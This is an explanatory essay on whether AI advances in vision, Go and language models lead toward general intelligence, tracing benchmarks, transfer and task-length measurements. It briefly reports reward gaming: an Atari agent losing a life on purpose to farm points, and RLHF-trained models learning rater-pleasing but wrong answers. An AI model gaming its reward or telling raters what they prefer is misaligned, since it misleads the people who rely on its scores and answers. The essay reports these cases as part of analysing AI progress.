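# Does AI progress in vision, language and games point toward general intelligence, and which missing capability could bring the next leap?

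## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face or planning a journey. The field has two aims. One is narrow AI, which does one particular task well. The other is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the range of mental abilities. In 2021, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of Stanford's long-running AI100 study, still classed every leading AI application of the time as narrow.

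A common claim is that AI has advanced mainly in image recognition, language and games that a computer can score, and that general intelligence needs something more, perhaps a better way to represent knowledge or the ability to form goals. The claim has a factual part, about where progress has occurred, and an inference from those facts about what current methods can become. The inference could be wrong even if the facts are right, because progress in three areas might still lead to general intelligence if abilities learned there carry over to other work. It is also possible that AI could progress in every area and still have a gap that more progress of the same kind would never close.

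Both parts of the claim appear in writing from 2016 and 2017. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, gave the factual part in KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch* (2016). He wrote that AI had succeeded on problems whose objectives people could quantify without controversy, but had made little progress on conversation and medical decision-making. Sarah Constantin made the inference explicit in her blog post *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017). She argued that if general intelligence arrived within a century or so, it would come through a conceptual breakthrough and not merely from enlarging the systems of the day. She was answering well-informed people who thought larger systems would soon be enough. That dispute is still open. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called it an empirical question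 and said he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs proved necessary.

### Neural networks, training and benchmarks

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the outcome on. The weights hold whatever the network has learned, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can do quite different jobs. "Deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers. The idea of neural networks dates from the 1950s, but, as the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus explained for the OECD, only small ones were practical until researchers had very large datasets and graphics processors, which were first developed for video games.

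Training sets a network's weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this millions of times or more. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even as people give the system new input.

Training methods differ in where the measure of error comes from. In supervised learning, people provide the answers, for instance by labelling photographs. In self-supervised learning, the data already contain the answers. For example, the program hides a word in a sentence and the network has to predict it, so any text can be used without labelling. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts, often in a simulated environment, and receives a reward, such as points in a game, instead of a correct answer. Training then makes the actions that earned reward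 more likely. All three methods require somebody to choose in advance a number to raise or lower, and Lipton based his argument on this requirement.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GLUE, for example, combines nine tasks on short English texts. Its creators released it in May 2018, and by June 2019 the best systems scored higher than non-expert people, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*. The report quotes Sam Bowman, whose group developed GLUE, as saying that the field had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". A system can raise its score by exploiting statistical regularities in a particular dataset, so a high score is evidence of an ability but doesn't prove that the system has it.

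### The record up to 2019

In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) collected published results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. They stopped updating the collection after that year. They sorted problems under headings such as vision, game playing, written language, spoken language, music, learning to learn, and safety. The collection has many results for image classification, chess, Atari video games, speech transcription and translation, but under "learning to learn" it mostly lists problems rather than results. One of those problems, marked as unsolved, is to build a single system that solves every other solved problem in the collection. Eckersley and Nasser also noted that the test for transferring skill from one arcade game to another still needed a clearer specification.

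The second record is a count of papers on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before peer review. The AI Index found that computer vision had been the largest AI category there since 2014, until machine learning overtook it in 2019. Papers on language had multiplied almost sixtyfold since 2010, compared with a little over twentyfold for AI as a whole. *AI eating software*, from the research foundation Nesta, found a similar pattern for deep learning. The ten categories that had adopted the technique most made up a third of all papers on the archive and 94.5% of the deep-learning papers. Much of the activity was in vision, sound and language.

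Paper counts measure where researchers worked, not what they achieved, and they don't fit the claim perfectly. Robotics papers grew more than thirtyfold over the same years, faster than the field. But results outside the favoured areas do look more limited. The AI Index followed one challenge, Omniglot, in which a single model has to perform five tasks, including recognising a new handwritten character from one example, breaking characters into parts, and inventing new ones. Recognition had improved notably in three years, and the other four tasks less. Brenden Lake, who created the challenge, said that it had no official leaderboard and could not be reduced to one number. Some years earlier, in informal estimates that the economist Robin Hanson gathered in Overcoming Bias' *AI Progress Estimate*, Murray Shanahan guessed that research on knowledge representation had come 10% of the way to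 human level in twenty years, and Melanie Mitchell guessed 5% for reasoning by analogy.

So the factual part was roughly right about AI up to 2019, but it no longer describes the field. Eckersley and Nasser listed the reading of scientific and technical documents separately from ordinary reading comprehension because, they wrote, researchers would "certainly" solve it "with separate efforts". Developers now routinely test one large language model, a network that learns by predicting text, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

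### Why progress came where it did

The usual explanation has three conditions: plentiful data, automatic scoring (a check that needs no human judgement, such as a game result), and attempts that are easy to repeat. People who build these systems give overlapping versions of it. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis listed what his laboratory looks for in a scientific problem: a space of possible answers too large to search exhaustively, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, asked how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires it to be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automated reward. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, went furthest and proposed that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how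 easily a solution can be verified. He also emphasised speed, which he thought was why digital progress had been faster than progress in the physical world.

Atari games meet all three conditions. Software that imitates the console can produce as many screens as needed, the game keeps its own score, and it can be restarted after a loss. By 2017, RL systems played most of these games better than people. These conditions favour a high score, but the score may not measure the skill the designers had in mind. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) observes that a system playing the brick-breaking game Breakout found the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall to bounce the ball behind it, yet moved its paddle in jerks and gave no sign of having learned how a ball rebounds. In Road Runner, a system might lose a life on purpose to stay on the first level, where it could collect more points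 than on the second.

Judging the proposal that people should eat only bison and broccoli, an example of Wei's, meets none of the three conditions. Hardly anyone has lived that way, so there are almost no data. No program can score the result, since people would first have to agree how to weigh energy at forty against health at eighty. A single trial takes years. No system could practise this task by RL in any ordinary sense, but one might still give a sensible opinion on the diet because it has learned from a great deal of text about nutrition. The three conditions determine which tasks a system can practise, but the inference to general intelligence depends on how much it can do with what it has practised elsewhere.

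Lipton chose conversation as an example of a problem with no agreed objective, since a machine could aim to be engaging, kind or informative. People still have no single score for good conversation, but language models converse fluently. They gained much of that skill by learning to predict the next word, a task that does have a score and plenty of text to train on. In his other example, a doctor must trade length of life against its quality, differently for each patient, and the objective is still in dispute.

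The evidence for the explanation also has a weakness. Wei supported his rule by pointing out that AI had solved most proposed benchmarks, and added that a benchmark without easy verification would struggle to become popular. If so, tasks that nobody can score drop out of the record before any system can fail at them, and the solved benchmarks will be checkable tasks whether or not his rule is true. The EFF collection has the same bias.

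### Three definitions of general intelligence

Whether progress in vision, language and games points toward general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means, and current definitions measure different things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and thirty-two co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this with the kinds of mental tests psychologists give to people. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at new tasks, and made the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

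Suppose AI kept improving quickly, but only at tasks where a computer can check the result. That could meet OpenAI's definition if most paid work can be checked this way. It would not meet the educated-adult definition, because an AI that is superb at mathematics but has no lasting memory lacks something every educated adult has. Chollet's definition depends on how little practice the system needs for the next unfamiliar task. The number of tasks it has already mastered hardly matters, because a developer with enough training data can train a system to do any one of them well.

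Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of four kinds of definition, the claim passed only under the one that simply counts task performance. It failed under the educated-adult and skill-acquisition definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic one for lack of evidence on how much human labour AI had replaced. A single author did all the scoring, on systems that developers have since surpassed, so the individual verdicts may have changed, but the finding that the verdict depends on the definition is harder to dismiss.

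### Evidence for and against each part

Testing the factual part of the claim requires comparing AI progress on tasks that people find about equally hard, some of which meet the three conditions and some of which don't. Rapid gains in work whose results take months to appear, or that experts can only judge by reading, would be evidence against the claim. If progress on such work kept lagging despite serious effort and money, that would support it. Some of this evidence has to come from human judges because of the bias in benchmarks.

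Most evidence on this inference concerns transfer, which means using an ability learned on one kind of task for a different kind. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted by Constantin in 2017, wrote that progress so far had shown "general approaches for building narrow systems", which did not necessarily mean much progress towards general systems. Researchers who use the same method to train one system on chess and another on protein shapes have a general method but two narrow systems. If a single system handles both tasks with the same weights, and then does well at a third task it was not trained on, its ability has transferred.

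Correlated scores are a weaker kind of evidence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 19 language models like people sitting a set of mental tests and found that one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks. In people the usual figure is 40–60%. On a similar set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024, many of them trained to reason at length, though only four of those models had complete scores. The 90% figure does not establish that the abilities are related, because later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which produces a common factor even among unrelated abilities. All five benchmarks are also text tasks with answers that a program can check, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether models also improve at other kinds of work.

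If a particular capability is missing, systems should keep failing at tasks that depend on it even as they grow larger and improve elsewhere, and the failures should stop when developers supply it. If the failures fade with size and training alone, the capability was not missing in the sense meant here. Supplying a missing capability might not produce a sudden jump, meaning an advance worth many years at the earlier rate, because the capability could still arrive gradually.

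## Image recognition and Go

Image recognition and the board game Go, two of AI's best-known successes of the 2010s, both met all three conditions that favour rapid progress. AI overtook a trained person on the standard test of image recognition in 2015 and the best human Go players by about 2017. The trained image networks were also useful for other visual tasks, whereas the trained Go networks could only play Go.

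### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators presented it in 2009 because researchers were short of training data. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of the photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, some as similar as two breeds of dog. Every team could train its system on the same pictures, and the system then had to label new ones. It could make five guesses for each picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five was right.

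In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet. It was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across a picture, so it can detect a pattern anywhere after learning it once. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer scores each of the 1,000 categories. Training was supervised, meaning that the network learned from pictures people had labelled, but nobody had to describe what a leopard looks like.

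AlexNet got 16.4% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8%, so without AlexNet the record would not have improved. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates the gain at three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how one converts error into progress, but that rate comes from only two years of contests.

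The method behind this gain was old. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, quotes an email from 2013 in which Yann LeCun called it "my good old convolutional net". He credited the victory to a very efficient program for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week on one machine, and to eight months of trying out refinements. Most entrants switched to deep convolutional networks the next year, and the winning error kept falling:

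| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers then retired the classification contest, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says had essentially served its purpose. Researchers kept using the pictures with a stricter measure that counts only a system's first guess. For one network in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), the correct label was missing from its top five guesses 4.47% of the time, but its first guess was wrong 18.68% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, the best system was right 91% of the time by 2021, and the record rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

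Networks passed "human level" on ImageNet in early 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%. The human figure of 5.1% came from one person who had practised on hundreds of pictures and worked with thirteen example photographs beside each category name. A second person had an error of 12.0%. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training had a median error of 19%. People's mistakes came mostly from fine distinctions or from not knowing that a category existed. A network trained to distinguish 120 breeds of dog has an advantage on such pictures that has little to do with eyesight. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

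### What the image networks could do elsewhere

A network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories also learns to detect edges and textures. These occur in every photograph, so a developer with a new visual task can keep most of the trained weights, replace the last layer, and continue training on a smaller set of pictures. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested how far a better network for naming objects would also help to locate them. Their ResNet had up to 152 layers. On COCO, a dataset for locating objects in a scene, it brought a relative improvement of 28%, which they attributed solely to the deeper network. Their entries based on ResNet also won contests in outlining objects pixel by pixel. The learning did transfer between tasks, but all of them used photographs, and each still needed its own labelled examples and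 further training.

Transfer was much weaker when the pictures themselves changed. People usually photograph a television from the front, for example. *Objaverse* (2022) describes a test for this bias that used digital models of objects. A program made pictures of each object from twelve random angles against a plain background. A network recognised a far larger share of the objects from at least one of the twelve angles than from a single random angle. Some of that gap is inevitable, since twelve attempts offer more chances than one, but the object and background stayed the same, so the angle must have made the difference.

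Networks also rely on backgrounds. If most training pictures of cows contain grass, grass is a useful clue. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites experiments in which networks could still identify the object's category after researchers removed the object from the picture.

Barbu and colleagues built a dataset called ObjectNet to control for such biases. It has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and its licence forbids training on them. The images vary more than ImageNet's in rotation, scale and how much of the object is visible, and they break the usual links between objects and backgrounds. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so researchers could test existing networks on familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar conditions. Accuracy dropped by about 40–45%, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*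 (2022).

That figure may overstate the weakness. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes Barbu and colleagues for giving whole cluttered scenes to networks built to name a single object. When Ali Borji let networks classify the object in isolation, much of the drop disappeared. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency* takes this as evidence that backgrounds caused most of the drop. But cropping a picture also removes the other objects in it, so the networks may have made some of the original errors by correctly naming a different object in the scene.

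Visual reasoning requires more than naming objects. In the Visual Question Answering challenge, a system must answer an open question about a picture by combining what it sees with language and common sense. The AI Index reported a best accuracy of 75.28% in 2019, and Stanford HAI reported 84.3% in 2022, compared with about 80% for humans. People score well below 100% because they disagree or word the same answer differently, so a system can beat them partly by learning which answer people give most often. Devi Parikh, who works on the challenge, said that there had been "no silver bullet" and credited a series of improvements, including training networks on language first and then reusing what they had learned. Developers have since built image input into large language models, so the same system now often answers questions about photographs and writes essays and programs.

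### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In chess the figures are about 35 and 80. No computer can examine every continuation, so a Go program has to limit how many moves it considers at each turn and how many turns it looks ahead. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used a separate neural network to do each of these. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo worked.

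The policy network reduces the number of moves to consider by giving each legal move in a position a probability. The team used a convolutional network, the kind used to recognize photographs, and treated the board as a 19-by-19 image. They trained it on 30 million positions from games on an internet server to predict the move a strong human player had made. It was right on 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

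The team then copied this network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The best earlier network of this kind, trained only on human moves, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

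The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to look as far ahead. When the network was first trained on human games, it memorised their results and did much worse on new games, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but have the same winner. The team solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each.

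During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which builds a branching record of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards, at each step taking the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the search therefore favours moves that a strong player would probably make, but as N grows, u shrinks and Q matters more.

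When a simulation reaches a new position, the policy network supplies P for each available move. The value network then gives an estimate v of the position, and a much faster, cruder move predictor plays the game to the end, which gives a result z. AlphaGo combines them as (1 − λ)v + λz and updates Q for every move on the path. Equal weighting (λ = 0.5) worked best, winning at least 95% of games against versions that used only v or only z. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

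AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human moves than with the stronger version trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presumed that people choose a more varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

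### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo still needed human games to learn from. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version that learned only by playing itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

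AlphaZero has one network, which starts with random weights and outputs both move probabilities and an expected result. The network guides a search that looks ahead and so chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better choices to learn from, and the cycle repeats. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace reads DeepMind's own chart as showing that AlphaZero reached a chess rating just below 3,500.

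Programmers still had to give AlphaZero the rules, because its search used them to compute the board after each move it considered. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers. Another part takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next set of numbers and any reward. The search uses these predictions instead of the real rules to work out what each move would lead to. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero, and it also learned Atari games, for which AlphaZero's search would have needed a simulator.

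MuZero still needed a real game to practise on, because the game determined which moves were legal in the current position and who had won. DeepMind had stopped supplying human examples and then the rules, but training still depended on an automatic score. Developers later used the same kind of practice in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Learning to predict the world outside games is a harder problem.

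### Whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump

When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a victory was at least a decade away. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Miles Brundage thought this was somewhat exaggerated, mainly because of hardware.

Go programs have Elo ratings, on which a player who leads by 200 points should win about three quarters of the games. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. Brundage (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was rated around 2,200. The largest, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, was rated well over 3,000. More hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength. The smallest version was only slightly better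 than Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest earlier programs, and Crazy Stone had run on slightly fewer ordinary processors and no graphics processors.

In the earlier *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace found that doubling the computation added about 100 points to a Go program's rating, and less at higher levels. Going from one graphics processor to 280 is about eight doublings, or 800 points at that rate, which is close to the difference DeepMind measured. An amateur rank is about 230 points, and Go programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year. On these figures, the extra hardware added about as much as three or four years of ordinary progress.

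Brundage also took into account that DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs. Other programs were already improving quickly with neural networks, and one from Facebook had gained two or three ranks in a few months. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass the best human players in four years, which Brundage judged to be one year off.

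Hardware cannot explain everything, however. The policy network that beat Pachi without any search did not need a large cluster to play. A reader commenting on Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* says that the version that beat Ke Jie in 2017 ran on a single machine. That machine's specialised chip makes the comparison inexact, but AlphaGo had become stronger while using fewer machines, so DeepMind must also have improved the method.

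The Slate Star Codex essay discusses AlphaGo as part of a disagreement over how quickly AI will cross the range of human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI might pass through the human range almost at once. Go seemed to support him, since no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But Grace looked at a longer period and found that Go programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, so they took about thirty years to cross the human range.

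Chess programs also took decades to cross the range of human skill, gaining about 50 rating points a year between 1985 and 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years and coincided with the rating association's move to faster computers, as Grace had noticed. On ImageNet, by contrast, programs took only three years to get from the level of untrained people to that of a trained person. AlphaGo's success looks sudden if progress is measured from the first victory over a professional, but gradual if measured from the first over a beginner. Brundage estimated that it came perhaps a few years ahead of the trend.

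### One method, separate players

Hassabis argued that AlphaGo represented more general progress than Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because AlphaGo's techniques were general-purpose. AlphaZero supported his claim about the techniques, since the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go without needing expert knowledge of any of them from DeepMind.

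DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting each time from random weights, and each network's trained weights were useful only in its own game. The Go network could not process a chess position, because its input was designed for a board of a different size with different pieces, and its output was a set of points on which to place a stone. A strong Go player who takes up chess is also a beginner, but already knows to consider the opponent's reply. AlphaZero considered replies in both games only because programmers had written that step into its search.

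Networks trained on ImageNet did better in this respect because developers could reuse the weights themselves, though only for other visual tasks and usually after more training. Brundage wrote in 2016 that a general system would need to transfer what it had learned, and that this kind of progress "has yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment".

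## Language models: many skills from predicting text

Language models were the first widely used systems that could do many different tasks with one set of weights, unlike the networks for Go and for images. The same large language model can translate a letter and then find the error in a computer program. This could be the transfer that Brundage found missing in 2016, or developers may have trained one network on a very large number of separate skills.

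### Predicting the next word

Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible token a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the error is −ln p, which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error over billions or trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

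Almost any skill helps a network predict the next word in some text. Predicting the word after "The capital of Kenya is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a network that can do the sum. Next-word prediction meets all three conditions for rapid progress, but the skills a network learns from it don't have to. For example, no program can reliably score a letter for tact, but a network can learn a good deal about tact by predicting the words in such letters.

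OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 network with 175 billion weights, gained a range of skills from predicting text. Its developers tested it with few-shot prompts, which give a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one for the network to complete. The weights stay the same, so the network loses whatever it picked up from the examples once they leave its input. GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test. It solved every two-digit addition problem and 80% of the three-digit ones, but fewer than 10% of those with five digits. When the developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems, they found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. A network with 13 billion weights solved only about half of the two-digit problems, which suggests that the skill depends on size.

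Language models' skills were uneven from the start. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which most people find easier than trivia.

### Human feedback and practice at reasoning

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it might follow a question with another question, as in a list, instead of answering it. In 2022 OpenAI described further training to correct this. People wrote good answers for the network to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

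A network that small can't have held more knowledge than GPT-3, so the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use. It also partly addressed Lipton's point that conversation has no agreed objective. People could not write down a formula for a good answer, but developers could turn people's choices between answers into a score and train the model to raise it. This score is rough, since a model can learn to give answers that raters prefer but that are wrong.

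The next stage was reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning. Language models solve more hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to do so at length. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a version of the method in January 2025. Its model attempted each mathematics problem many times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. One model received no human examples of good reasoning during this training, and its score on AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

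This is close to what AlphaZero did, except that the model began with everything it had learned from text. The training also depends on automatic scoring again. People preferred an early version of o1 to OpenAI's previous model for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some kinds of writing. Developers have since extended this kind of practice to mathematical proofs and parts of AI research.

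### Gato, an early test of breadth

In May 2022, Google DeepMind tried a different way to give one system many skills. Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion weights, played Atari games, captioned pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted all the data, including button presses and joint movements, into sequences of tokens and trained the network to predict what came next. For the games and the robot, most of the data were recordings of other systems that could already do the task.

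One DeepMind executive declared that "the game is over" in the search for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, a sceptical reply in Scientific American, pointed out that Gato could do all the tasks DeepMind reported, but rarely as well as other systems of the time. Gato's first caption for a photograph of a baseball pitcher was correct, but its next two described players who were not in the picture.

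The sceptic argued better in that exchange, though I would emphasize a different objection. Gato showed that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, but it was trained on examples of nearly all of them. DeepMind also tested it on four tasks left out of the original training. Gato needed demonstrations of each, and the earlier training didn't clearly help with one of them, the Atari game Boxing.

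Later language models have also been tested on robot tasks. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists robotics, black-hole physics and software migration among the areas where the model made progress.

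### One number for each model

If a common ability lies behind these skills, a single number for each model should predict most of its scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

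C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how steeply the score rises around that point, and it is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and his co-authors fixed both by assigning difficulty 0 and slope 1 to WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. OpenAI had reported 87.5%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get 93%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, the predicted scores are 6% for GPT-4 and 61% for GPT-5. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 points on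 one test and 55 on the other, which is a good reason to distrust any claim of a leap that rests on a single benchmark.

A single capability number for each model fits benchmark scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures come from the scores used in the fitting, which is easier than predicting new ones. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues used capability to predict how long a task each model could complete, as measured by a different research group. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

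The number's prediction errors differ by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on the software test. Ho and his co-authors cautiously interpret this as a sign that the companies train for different things. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second factor that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Its author called this factor "Claudiness".

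The good fit has the same weakness as Krakauer's common factor, because one number would fit well even if developers had improved fifty unrelated skills separately. The benchmarks also test mathematics and reasoning more than other skills, so the number may mostly measure those two.

### Task lengths in different domains

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculates horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. It treats self-driving separately, using data on Tesla cars.

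On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at about the same rate. At one doubling every four months, a fifty-fold increase takes a little under two years, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling around every 20 months.

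A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has a single level of ability. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the gap. They accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the screen-based test, and a system that can't click a button will fail even two-minute tasks, whatever else it can do. But models also had short time horizons on the browser test, where they can read the page as text.

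METR found no domain in which progress had clearly stalled, but the selection of domains limits what we can conclude from this. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when models are about to make progress on it. The tests also barely measure the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

By 2026 the software measurements had outgrown the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. It also repeats the expectation that horizons across all paid work will differ by several powers of ten. Its own tasks are tidy, with success criteria that a program can check, and agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.)

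### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of work that only people can judge. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI paid for the judging and bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief and the files needed to do each job. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

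An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

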